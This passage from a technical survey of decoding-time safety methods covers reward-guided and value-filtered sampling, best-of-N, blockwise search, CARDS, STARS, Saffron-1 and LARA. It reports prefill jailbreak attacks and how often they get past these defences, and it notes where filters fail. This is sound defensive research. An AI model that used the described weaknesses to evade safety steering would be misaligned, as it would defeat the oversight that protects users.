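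In early experiments, the benefit of token-level guidance depended on the reward. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded long responses, it gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than DPO and other fine-tuning methods, but it offered little improvement over them for helpfulness and harmlessness. That weaker result may be due to inaccurate scores as much as to the way token probabilities were adjusted, because the value models ranked only about 63% of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons correctly.

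### Multiplying by the value itself

The tilt optimises one token at a time, whereas RLHF optimises whole responses. The solution for whole responses looks similar, but it multiplies the probability of each complete response by e^λr, where r is the final score. Nobody can compute this distribution directly, because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that a token-by-token sampler can still reproduce it exactly. The sampler must multiply each token's base probability by the average of e^λr over the base model's continuations, whereas the tilt uses e^λV, where V is the average of r over those continuations.

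If r is 1 for safe responses and 0 for unsafe ones, that average is 1 + (e^λ − 1)V. For large λ it is nearly proportional to V, so the rule becomes multiplying each probability by V and rescaling. "Force", "Call" and "Ask" then get about 0.25, 0.56 and 0.20. These probabilities are close to the tilt's, but unlike the tilt, this rule with exact values produces the same distribution of responses as the base model would if all its unsafe responses were discarded. "Force" can keep a 25% chance because the sampler also guides the rest of the response toward the one in five continuations of "Force" that end safely.

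Learned values are never exact, and small errors can build up. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a response is acceptable if it contains no c. A correct sampler would write a and b equally often. Suppose the learned value is 10% too high whenever the last letter is a. The sampler then writes a 52.4% of the time, which nobody would notice in a short text. Over 1,000 letters, it writes about 24 more a's than expected, or one and a half standard deviations. Over 10,000 letters, the excess is nearly five standard deviations, so the sampler's texts hardly overlap with the correct ones. The sampler still never writes c, so the example shows a drift in the text's composition but no loss of safety.

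In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the scores reflect a poor choice of token only one step later. When the token is chosen, every candidate gets the same score, so guidance has no effect. They therefore propose a sampler that sometimes erases tokens and tries again. They also prove that errors do not build up if the learned values have the averaging property of true values. CD-Q training pushes a value model toward this property but cannot guarantee it.

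### ARGS and its additive rule

ARGS adds the reward to the base model's output instead of multiplying probabilities. Khanov and colleagues define the score of a token as

$$s(v)=\text{LM}(v)+w\,r(v)$$

where LM(v) is the base model's output for the token, r(v) is the reward of the text with that token added, and w is a fixed weight. V can take the place of the reward model's score r.

Einbinder and colleagues read LM(v) as a probability. With w = 1, "Force" scores 0.8, "Call" 1.2 and "Ask" 1.05, so the greedy version of ARGS always picks "Call". In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the same rule with log-probabilities. "Call" still wins, but only narrowly, with a score of −0.304 against −0.311. At w = 0.5 the two versions disagree, and the log version picks "Force". A published weight is therefore of little use unless the paper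 also states whether the reward was added to a probability or a log-probability.

In log form, the greedy version of ARGS picks the most probable token of the tilted distribution. The stochastic version samples from a softmax of the scores, which at temperature 1 is exactly the tilted distribution over the top k tokens. Khanov and colleagues found that the greedy version reached a higher average reward (6.87 against 6.56), while the stochastic version produced more varied text. Raising w increased the average reward up to a point and then reduced it, and large weights also made responses less coherent. The researchers suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the response as a whole.

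The more recent *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* guided Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a strong reward model and tested it against attacks in which the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and the model continues it. ARGS lowered the share of successful attacks from 54.0% to 43.1%, while best-of-N with 64 samples lowered it to 34.3%. ARGS also reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 4.0%.

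### A hard threshold

Value-filtered decoding, the method of Einbinder and colleagues, removes every token whose value is below the safety threshold h and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_h(v)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(v)\ge h\}}{Z_h}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $Z_h$ is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. The filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of all distributions that avoid the blocked tokens. With h = 0.5, the filter removes "Force", while "Call" and "Ask" keep their ratio of three to one and get probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

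| Rule | "Force" | "Call" | "Ask" | Expected V | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.485 | 0 |
| Tilt, λ = 2 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| ARGS, greedy, w = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Filter, h = 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

A stronger tilt can match the filter's expected value, so that value alone doesn't make the filter the better rule. At λ = 8, the tilt also reaches 0.91, with a slightly smaller divergence of 0.90, and leaves "Force" a 0.5% chance. The filter's advantage is that it leaves the base probabilities unchanged when every candidate is above the threshold, while the tilt still shifts probability toward slightly safer tokens at every step.

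Filtering with exact values never lowers the chance of a safe ending. The proof works backward from the last token. At each step, removing the tokens whose values are below h either raises the average value or leaves it unchanged.

Exact values would make every response safe, provided that at least one first token passes the filter. A prefix's value is the average of the values of its possible next tokens, so if it is at least h, at least one of those tokens also has a value of at least h and passes the filter. For a complete response, V is 1 if the response is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so any threshold above zero blocks a token that would complete an unsafe response. In this ideal case, h affects how early the filter intervenes and how often it does so unnecessarily.

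### How often the filter disturbs safe responses

The value of a response can dip below the threshold and recover. A filter then changes a response that would have ended safely anyway, and the change may cost helpfulness or style for no gain in safety. Einbinder and colleagues bound how often this happens with exact values:

$$P\big(V_t<h \text{ at some } t \,\big|\, \text{safe}\big)\;\le\;\frac{h}{1-h}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\,\Big|\,\text{safe}\right]$$

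Here p is the probability that the base model responds safely to a prompt, and the average is over safe responses. Prompts with a higher p produce more safe responses, so they have more weight in the average. The average therefore equals the base model's overall share of unsafe responses divided by its share of safe ones. If 90% of responses are safe, that ratio is 1/9, and the filter disturbs at most 4.8% of safe responses at h = 0.3, 11% at h = 0.5 and 44% at h = 0.8.

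The proof follows the odds that the response will be unsafe, divided by the same odds at the start:

$$S_t=\frac{1-V_t}{V_t}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This ratio, S, starts at 1. By Bayes' rule, it equals the probability of the text so far among the base model's unsafe responses, divided by its probability among the safe ones. Each new token multiplies S by the same kind of ratio, computed for that token given the text so far. To average this multiplier over safe responses, we weight each token's ratio by the token's probability among safe responses. The denominators cancel, leaving the token probabilities among unsafe responses, which add up to one. S therefore stays the same on average over safe responses, which makes it a martingale.

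By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale starting at 1 has at most a one-in-m chance of ever reaching m. The same limit applies to a gambler who enters a fair game with one euro, because a better than one-in-nine chance of reaching nine euros would make the average winnings exceed the stake. For a prompt with p = 0.9, the odds of an unsafe response start at 1 to 9. V falls below 0.5 only when those odds pass 1 to 1, which requires S to exceed 9 and happens in at most one in nine safe responses.

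### Restoring the guarantee for a learned value model

The cancellation in this proof works only if V is the true probability of a safe ending. For example, if a learned value model underestimates safety on certain topics, S can rise on average even in safe responses, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. Such errors are substantial in practice. In the study by Einbinder and colleagues, the average gap between predicted and observed safety rates was 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the part of the response.

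Conformal calibration sets the threshold h from data and makes no assumption about the accuracy of the scores. It starts with safe responses that the base model wrote to prompts kept out of training. For each response, the procedure records the value model's lowest value at any token. The filter would have disturbed the response exactly when that minimum is below h. To disturb at most a share α of safe responses, given n calibration responses, the procedure chooses the highest h that leaves no more than ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 of the recorded minimums below it. With 999 responses and α = 0.05, that means at most 49.

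The guarantee holds for any value model, even one that outputs random numbers, but if the scores are poor, the threshold must be set so low that the filter achieves little. Better scores allow a higher threshold for the same α. The method requires new prompts to resemble the calibration prompts. It also controls only the average, so the filter could change 2% of safe cooking answers and 40% of safe medical ones and still meet a 5% limit overall. It limits unnecessary changes but doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch a given share of harmful responses.

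### Tests against other methods

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter with three small open-weight models: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. The value model was a small classifier on the base model's hidden states, trained on 16 or 24 sampled responses to each of 5,000 prompts. One language model both labelled the training responses and judged the results.

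The experiment compared the filter with ordinary sampling, ARGS, controlled decoding (the exponential tilt over a sample of candidate tokens) and CARDS. CARDS draws tokens from the base model and accepts each one with a probability that depends on its value and on a target that rises as the response gets longer. All the guided methods used the same value model, so the comparison was between their rules for choosing tokens.

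At a given level of harmlessness, the filter's responses were the most similar to the base model's on all three datasets. Its trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness was comparable to or better than that of the other methods on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and no better on PKU-SafeRLHF. The benefit came mainly from responses that were already safe, which the other methods altered and sometimes made worse. On unsafe responses, the filter did about as well as the other methods.

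The similarity comparison probably overstates the filter's advantage over the other methods. The filter keeps the base model's random draw whenever the token passes, so many of its responses are identical to the original. The other methods draw afresh, and even the unguided base model would seldom write the same response twice. Einbinder and colleagues report that every response from the other methods differed from the base model's, even with a tilt of λ = 0.2. A tilt that small changes the odds between two tokens by at most 22%, so some of the difference must come from random sampling.

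The results depended heavily on α, the permitted rate of unnecessary intervention. The base model's responses were harmless 84% of the time on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails.

| α | HH-RLHF: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
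| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

The measured rate of unnecessary intervention closely followed the limit, α, throughout, so the guarantee worked as intended. But at α = 0.05, a limit that a cautious developer might want, the filter made responses no safer than the base model's. Clear gains on both datasets began only at 0.45, which lets the filter disturb almost half of all safe responses.

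Helpfulness fell as harmlessness rose, but the figures have standard errors of about 3.5 points. The judge also had instructions to count refusals as unhelpful, along with safe alternatives offered in response to harmful requests, so part of the measured decline comes from the filter working as intended.

HenDav's *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, a value model released with the filtering software, shows the same pattern. On 2,178 prompts from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, filtering lowered the share of unsafe responses from 46.2% to 35.9%, but the average score from a separate helpfulness model also fell, from 0.532 to 0.466. The value model predicts the probability of harm, so its recommended threshold of 0.3 corresponds to h = 0.7. HenDav writes that the conformal threshold of about 0.8 (h = 0.2) "barely intervenes" and advises against using that threshold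 for steering.

### Adding noise to the scores

Einbinder and colleagues argue that the filter also tolerates errors in V better than the tilt does. In the car example, errors smaller than 0.3 don't change the filter's output, because they don't move any token across the threshold of 0.5. Any error that affects tokens unequally changes the tilt's output. If errors can be as large as η, the tilt can put a total probability of up to tanh(λη/2) on the wrong tokens, which is 10% for λ = 2 and η = 0.1 and 46% for λ = 10.

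The filter loses this stability near the threshold h. If the value model gave "Force" 0.51 instead of 0.2, the filter would restore the token to its full probability of 60%, while the tilt at λ = 2 would raise its probability from 26% to 40%. Einbinder and colleagues therefore favour the filter when few tokens have values close to h.

To test this, they added random noise to the values at every step, at five levels from zero to twice the scores' standard deviation. The filter's responses were harmless more often than controlled decoding's in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level. On PKU-SafeRLHF, 93.5% of the filter's responses were harmless without noise and 87.5% with the most noise, compared with 79.5% for controlled decoding at both levels. On HH-RLHF with the most noise, the rates were 94.5% for the filter and 89.0% for controlled decoding. Controlled decoding did better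 only on BeaverTails with noise equal to the scores' standard deviation, by 90.0% to 89.0%.

This is weak evidence of robustness. The filter was already ahead on all three datasets before any noise was added, and on two of them it lost more than controlled decoding did as noise rose from none to the maximum. Controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, which the researchers chose to match the two methods' implied thresholds. A tilt this weak barely uses the scores, so corrupting them can do little damage. The filter remained useful with very noisy scores, but a fair comparison of robustness would need a tilt that is as safe as the filter before noise is added.

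### Running the filter in practice

The software draws one token from the base model and keeps it if its value is at least h. If not, it draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes. This samples exactly from the filtered distribution, without computing it over the whole vocabulary, unless all 40 candidates fail. If they all fail, the software takes the one with the highest value, which is still below h, so the safety floor no longer holds.

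Such fallbacks occurred in fewer than 10% of responses at every setting except α = 0.85 on HH-RLHF, where about 70% of responses had at least one. Changing the number of candidates from 10 to 80 had no visible effect on harmlessness or helpfulness.

Filtering can also make a response worse. Einbinder and colleagues give six examples, and in three of them the base model's response was safe and the filtered one was not. When asked how to manipulate people emotionally, the base model warned about the damage manipulation does. The filter changed a word partway through, and the response went on to describe manipulative tactics. Blocking a token changes what the base model writes next, and when the value model is wrong, the new text may be more harmful.

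The filter needs a value model trained for each base model, and good test accuracy doesn't guarantee that the value model will steer well. HenDav describes one cause of poor steering. A model's hidden states differ slightly depending on whether it reads a whole text at once or generates it token by token. A value model trained on states from reading whole texts can classify responses well and still fail to steer, so the released version was trained on states recorded during generation.

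Scoring also takes time. With 40 candidates, Einbinder and colleagues' software generated about 70 tokens per second on HH-RLHF at α = 0.05 and 45 at α = 0.85. The slowdown is modest because most tokens pass at the first attempt, and for those the base model must compute the hidden state anyway to generate the next token.

Methods that score every candidate with a separate model are slower. ARGS calls its reward model k times per token, and with k = 10 Khanov and colleagues measured a 1.9-fold increase in generation time for a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Rashid and colleagues avoid the repeated calls with a reward model that scores the whole vocabulary in one pass. On a summarisation task, this cut the average time per response from 19.4 seconds to 2.99. They train the reward model to rate a prefix by its best possible continuation instead of its average one. This is risky for a safety score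 because a prefix that leads to disaster half the time would be rated on the continuations that go well.

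## Choosing among blocks and whole responses

Scoring every candidate token takes many calls to the scoring model, and the texts it compares differ by only one token. Alternatively, the base model can write longer pieces on its own, and the scoring model can be used only to choose among them.

| Method | What the base model samples | When the scorer runs | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
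| Best-of-N | N complete responses | At the end of each response | The highest-scoring response |
| Rejection sampling | Complete responses, one after another | At the end of each response | The first response that passes |
| Blockwise selection | N continuations of fixed length | At the end of each block | The highest-scoring block, which the next blocks continue |
| Beam search | Several continuations of each of k prefixes | After each round | The k highest-scoring prefixes |
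| Segment-level rejection sampling | One short segment at a time | At the end of each segment | The segment if it passes; otherwise the model writes another |

### Best-of-N and its distance from the base model

In the locked-car example, the base model answers safely 48.5% of the time. If it writes four answers, the chance that at least one is safe is 1 − 0.515⁴, or 93%. A scorer that always ranks safe answers above unsafe ones would then pick a safe one. The score can also combine two models, for example as reward minus a harm weight times cost.

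To see how far best-of-N moves the output from the base model's, let v be the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than a given one. For a random response, v is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N responses has a v below some level only if all N do, so the density of its v is $Nv^{N-1}$. Putting this density into the formula for KL divergence gives

$$KL(\pi_N\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\int_0^1 Nv^{N-1}\ln\big(Nv^{N-1}\big)\,dv\;=\;\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

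The bound is about 0.64 for N = 4 and 2.93 for N = 50. Many papers had used this formula as the exact divergence, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper limit. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N can at most make the good one certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact for long, open-ended answers, which almost never repeat. It was much too high for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", even at N = 20. Published comparisons that rely on the formula can therefore make best-of-N look worse than it is, but never better.

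*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in another way and adds a bound of N − 1 − ln N on the divergence in the opposite direction. For N = 50 this is about 45, which is so large because best-of-50 almost never returns the lower-scoring responses that the base model often writes.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that best-of-N beats a single base-model response at most N/(N + 1) of the time. If we draw N + 1 responses and let best-of-N choose from N of them, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to score highest, apart from ties. The limit is 80% for N = 4 and 98% for N = 50. A win here means a higher score from the scorer, and people may prefer the other response.

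### Sampling until a response passes

Rejection sampling sets a minimum score and draws responses until one reaches it. If a share w of the base model's responses pass, this takes 1/w draws on average, with a divergence of ln(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2. With w = 0.1, the method takes ten draws on average, has a divergence of 2.30 and wins 95% of the time. Best-of-10 has a divergence of at most 1.40 and wins at most 91% of the time. Best-of-26 has about the same divergence as the rejection sampler and can win 96% of the time, but it takes 26 draws. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-N gives more reward for a given divergence, while rejection sampling gives more for a given amount of computation.

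But the number of draws is unpredictable. With w = 0.1, about 4% of prompts need more than 30 draws. A jailbreak that leaves only one safe response in a thousand would require a thousand draws on average.

A sampler can instead accept each response with probability proportional to e^λr, which reproduces the optimal distribution for RLHF's objective. Rohatgi and colleagues note that this method is exact and needs no value model, but its running time grows with the largest ratio between a response's target probability and its base probability. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses an approximation that needs less computation, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to e^λr. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence of the ideal distribution from the resulting one is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n, or about 0.03 for λ = 2 and n = 50.

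### Selecting block by block

Blockwise selection applies best-of-N repeatedly within one response. With four candidates and 32-token blocks, the base model writes 16 blocks for a 128-token answer and the scorer makes four choices. Each choice can add as much divergence as one round of best-of-N, so for a response of length L and blocks of M tokens,

$$KL\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big\lceil \frac{L}{M}\Big\rceil\Big]\Big(\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}\Big)$$

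The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. In this example the limit is 4 × 0.636, or about 2.5. With 8-token blocks it would be 10.2.

Mudgal and colleagues provided the early evidence, using a small PaLM 2 model to generate text and to initialize the scorer. When they rewarded long responses, blockwise selection with a CD-Q value model and six candidates reached nearly the same length and divergence as best-of-50. Blockwise selection did much worse with CD-FUDGE's noisier values.

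For helpfulness and harmlessness, a larger PaLM 2 model compared the guided answers with the base model's. Blockwise selection raised the win rate substantially with either value model, which token-level guidance had not done, but it did not match best-of-N at the same divergence. It also fell short of best-of-N on summaries. Best-of-N had an advantage in these tests because the reward model scored its finished responses directly, while blockwise selection relied on value models trained to approximate that reward model.

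Some of the gain on helpfulness and harmlessness may have come from longer answers. Guidance toward that reward increased answer length, and the win rate fell when Mudgal and colleagues added a penalty to keep the length constant.

Shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate for a given divergence. The plot may exaggerate this disadvantage because, for blockwise selection, it shows an upper bound on the divergence rather than the measured value. The bound is likely to be looser for short blocks because the base model often generates the same short block more than once. The researchers tried no blocks longer than 32 tokens because the savings over best-of-N would have disappeared.

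The CD-Q scorer transferred successfully to larger PaLM 2 models, with one tested on length and another on helpfulness and harmlessness. The scorer could also improve a model already fine-tuned with DPO. At a total divergence of about 5, this combination needed eight candidates per block, compared with 32 for blockwise selection alone. With only four candidates, however, adding blockwise selection to the DPO model did no better on helpfulness and harmlessness than adding best-of-4.

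### Why longer pieces can be easier to judge

A block contains more evidence than a single token about how the response will end. Because V is a martingale when the base model writes without guidance, its typical total change grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If one token typically changes V by 0.02, a 32-token block typically changes it by about 0.11. A scorer with errors of around 0.05 can therefore often distinguish good blocks from bad ones, even though it can hardly rank single tokens.

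Where a piece ends also matters if the scorer is an ordinary reward model trained on finished responses. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) cut responses where the base model's uncertainty about the next token was high, since these points often separate complete units of meaning. Rewards for text cut there correlated more strongly with the full response's reward than rewards for text cut at fixed lengths did.

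*TreeBoN* (2024), which combines tree search with best-of-N, reports that in responses of more than 128 tokens, the reward for the first third had little correlation with the reward for the whole, even when the cut came at the end of a complete unit. Li and colleagues' finding may therefore apply only to short answers.

Selecting among longer pieces takes more computation and makes the user wait longer. For a 500-token answer, best-of-50 generates 25,000 tokens, and the user sees nothing until all 50 candidates are complete and scored. Blockwise selection with six candidates generates 3,000 tokens and can display the first block after 32 steps if the candidates run in parallel. However, the system cannot take back a block that the user has already read, which is a drawback for safety.

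### Beam search and where to spend the samples

Blockwise selection discards every candidate except one, so it can lose a block that scored second but would have led to the best answer. Beam search avoids this by keeping several partial texts, which the ordinary version ranks by probability and the reward-guided version ranks by score. If a reward-guided search keeps four partial texts and generates four continuations of each, it ranks 16 candidates per round and keeps the best four.

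Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, tested whether a system should draw more of its samples at the start of a response. For a four-block answer and a budget of 12 candidates, it might draw 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of three for each block. Drawing more samples early should help with safety because the opening often determines whether a response complies or refuses. In their main comparison, this did better than an even split, which did better than saving samples for the end.

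Front-loaded selection, using the same computing budget as best-of-30, had a higher win rate against the base model than best-of-30 did for all eight language models, by 5 to 14 percentage points. GPT-4.1 judged the harmlessness of responses to prompts from HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate was 89.4% with front-loaded selection and 75.4% with best-of-30.

Mudgal and colleagues found that blockwise selection fell short of best-of-N, but they compared the methods at equal divergence from the base model, while Quamar and colleagues compared them at equal computation. Choosing among 30 candidates in each of four blocks allows a divergence of up to 9.7, four times the limit for best-of-30. Blockwise selection can therefore raise the score further with the same number of tokens, but it also moves further from the base model.

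### Rejecting segments: CARDS and STARS

CARDS, Li and colleagues' method, applies rejection sampling to segments within a response. The base model writes until its uncertainty about the next token passes a threshold, or until the segment reaches a limit such as 32 tokens. A reward model then scores the prompt, the accepted text and the new segment together. The system accepts the segment with probability

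$$\min\Big(1,\;e^{(r-\tau(t))/\beta}\Big)$$

where r is the score, τ(t) the target score after t tokens and β the tolerance for low scores. A segment that meets the target always passes. With β = 0.5, one that misses it by a full point has a 13.5% chance. After a rejection, the base model writes a new segment from the same place. The target starts slightly above the score of the prompt alone and rises as the response gets longer, because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

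The next table shows the average number of model calls per response for Llama-7B on HH-RLHF prompts.

| Method | Base-model calls | Reward-model calls | Minutes per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96.2 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

ARGS generates no surplus text but makes 40 reward-model calls per token. Best-of-20 makes few reward-model calls but discards 19 of every 20 tokens. CARDS needs fewer calls in total than either. The time for best-of-20 averages 55 milliseconds per base-model call, which suggests that the candidates were generated one after another. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

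CARDS improved safety only slightly. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 100% to 93% for Llama-7B and from 71% to 63% for Mistral-7B. By contrast, Mistral-7B's general reward rose substantially, from an average of 5.05 to 12.49 on HH-RLHF.

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, argue that uncertainty is a poor signal for when to check the text, because a model can write something false or toxic with high confidence, and CARDS then delays the check. Segments of different lengths also slow down a server that processes requests in batches, because the whole batch waits for the longest segment before the reward model runs. STARS instead checks every request after a fixed number of tokens, such as 15 or 30.

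With 64 requests in a batch, STARS produced 185.0 accepted tokens per second using 15-token segments, compared with 120.5 for CARDS and 210.0 for unguided sampling. CARDS did better on quality, with GPT-4o preferring its answers to Llama-7B's own, or calling a tie, in 64.5% of cases, against 60.2% for STARS. In the speed test, neither method improved the answers much, with win rates of 51.5% for CARDS and 51.2% for STARS. Li and colleagues had reported a win-or-tie rate of 99% for CARDS against the same base model, with GPT-4 as judge. Such rates depend on the set-up, so comparing them across papers is unreliable.

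### Saffron-1: one call for all the branches

A search that tries many continuations may need a reward-model call for each one. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, measured how much compute this takes when the goal is safety. They guided Llama 3 8B with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, and attacked Llama 3 by writing the first ten tokens of a harmful answer for it. Llama 3 then wrote up to 32 more tokens.

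With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations (90 TFLOP) per answer, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search, and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of continuations and looks ahead before choosing one. Best-of-N calls the classifier only once per response, while the searches must score their branches repeatedly. Qiu and colleagues add that search methods for mathematics can also take a majority vote among final answers, which open-ended safety questions don't allow.

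They call the problem an exploration–efficiency dilemma. Raising the number of branches per prefix in beam search from two to four lowered attack success from 78.1% to 56.2%, but raised the computation from 122 to 320 TFLOP. By their efficiency measure, the wider search was worse. The measure is

$$\frac{\ln(\text{limit}/\text{computation})}{\text{attack success rate}}$$

and they set the limit at 500 TFLOP. With any limit above about 3,800, the wider search would have come out ahead, so this part of the argument depends on an arbitrary choice. The comparison with best-of-N at equal computation does not.

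Saffron-1 makes fewer reward-model calls by using what Qiu and colleagues call a multifurcation reward model. Like the LARA value model, it scores every possible next token in one pass. The search keeps N prefixes. For each prefix, it takes the base model's top-p tokens and looks up their scores from a single call. It then keeps the best N of all the extended prefixes and repeats. With 20 top-p tokens for each of 16 prefixes, an ordinary reward model would need 320 calls per step, while Saffron-1 needs 16.

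Qiu and colleagues trained the model on about four million scores, which they got by running Llama Guard on every prefix of the HH-RLHF conversations. Given a prefix, the model learns to predict Llama Guard's score after the next token in the conversation is added. It has no training targets for other possible next tokens, because scoring them all would take too much computation. Its predictions were mostly within one point of Llama Guard's scores, which ranged from −10 to 10.

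Some tokens, including many non-English ones, never occur in the training conversations, so their predicted scores are unreliable. Saffron-1 blocks these tokens. This prevents the search from choosing a token because of a meaningless high score, but it could also restrict answers in languages other than English.

Saffron-1 also saves computation by sharing stored results across its search. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The prefixes in a search often begin with the same tokens, so Saffron-1 stores the results for each shared beginning once, in a tree.

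Qiu and colleagues compared the methods at equal computation on two sets of harmful prompts:

| Method | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals | Attack success, Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron-1 needed about 60 TFLOP to reduce attack success to 40%, while best-of-N needed about 190, even when it used the same shared storage. Keeping more prefixes lowered attack success on Harmful HEx-PHI from 82.7% with one prefix to 49.7% with 16 and 33.6% with 64, the largest number tested.

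In sample answers, Saffron-1 varied the wording of its refusals more than a model trained with DeepAlign to resist the same attack. About 77% of the DeepAlign model's answers began with the same sentence. But the attack tests used only harmful prompts and very short outputs, so they don't measure the effect on ordinary requests or on long answers that turn harmful later. The scorer was trained to copy Llama Guard's verdict on the text so far, so it has the usual weakness of a reward model applied to prefixes. It also works only with base models that use the same tokenizer, and anyone who has the base model's weights can run that model without the search.

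### Letting a small model write most of the text

The methods above reduce scoring or discarded text, but the base model still generates every candidate. Speculative decoding reduces the large model's share of the work by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. In the standard version, the checks preserve the large model's distribution, so they can reject a good token because the large model would rarely generate it.

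*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) replaces this check with a score. The draft model writes one step of a solution, and a process reward model, which rates individual reasoning steps, scores it from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.7, the step stays. Otherwise, the large model writes that step. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter draft model and a 72-billion-parameter large model together solved 88.0%. The large model alone solved 85.6% and used nearly 4.4 times as much computation. Best-of-64 with the 7-billion-parameter model solved 86.2% and also used much more computation than the guided pair. The reward model adds little computation because it runs once per step, about 18 times per problem.

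The method did less well at general chat. With a reward model for whole responses as the scorer, the draft and large models together won 18.85% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The large model alone won 24.47%, and the draft model alone won 7.09%. The researchers had barely tuned the threshold, and the scorer was rating fragments, which it had not been trained to do.

Another weakness of a fixed threshold is that a low score for the draft always triggers the large model, even when the large model is unlikely to do better on that step. *Arbitrage* (2025) addresses this by calling the large model only when an improvement is predicted. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) avoids the delay of running a separate reward model by checking steps with signals from inside the language models. These systems aim to improve reasoning with less computation. Using them for safety would require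 a scorer that recognises harmful steps as reliably as a process reward model recognises mathematical errors.

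## Limiting harm while keeping answers useful

Best-of-N and the other selection methods need a single score for each candidate. To account for harm, developers usually subtract the cost, multiplied by a weight μ, from the reward. The weight sets how much reward the system will give up to lower the cost by one point, but it doesn't set how harmful the answers will be.

Suppose the base model has three complete answers for the user with the locked car and writes them equally often. Break-in instructions have a reward of 4 and a cost of 3. Advice to call a locksmith has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −3. A sampler multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward − μ × cost) and rescales:

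| Harm price μ | Break-in | Locksmith | Refusal | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 3.68 | 1.59 |
| 0.25 | 42% | 54% | 3% | 3.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.45 | 21% | 73% | 6% | 3.04 | −1.01 |
| 1 | 2% | 87% | 12% | 2.66 | −2.04 |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 73% | 27% | 2.19 | −2.27 |

If the developer wants an average cost of at most −1, a cost weight of 0.25 is too low to meet the limit. A weight of 2 meets it but reduces helpfulness more than necessary. Raising the weight from 1 to 2 mostly replaces locksmith advice with refusals, which lowers the average reward by 0.47 and the average cost by only 0.23. A weight of about 0.45 just meets the limit, but this value is hard to guess from the rewards and costs alone.

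### From a limit on harm to a price

LARA, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, starts from the limit and calculates the price. It takes over the objective of Safe RLHF but leaves the base model's weights alone:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\lambda}KL(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$$

Here r is the reward, c the cost, d the safety budget and λ the guidance strength. The averages are over both prompts and responses.

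LARA moves the limit into the objective as a charge of μ for every point by which the average cost exceeds d. For any fixed μ, the best distribution is then the exponential tilt, applied to whole responses:

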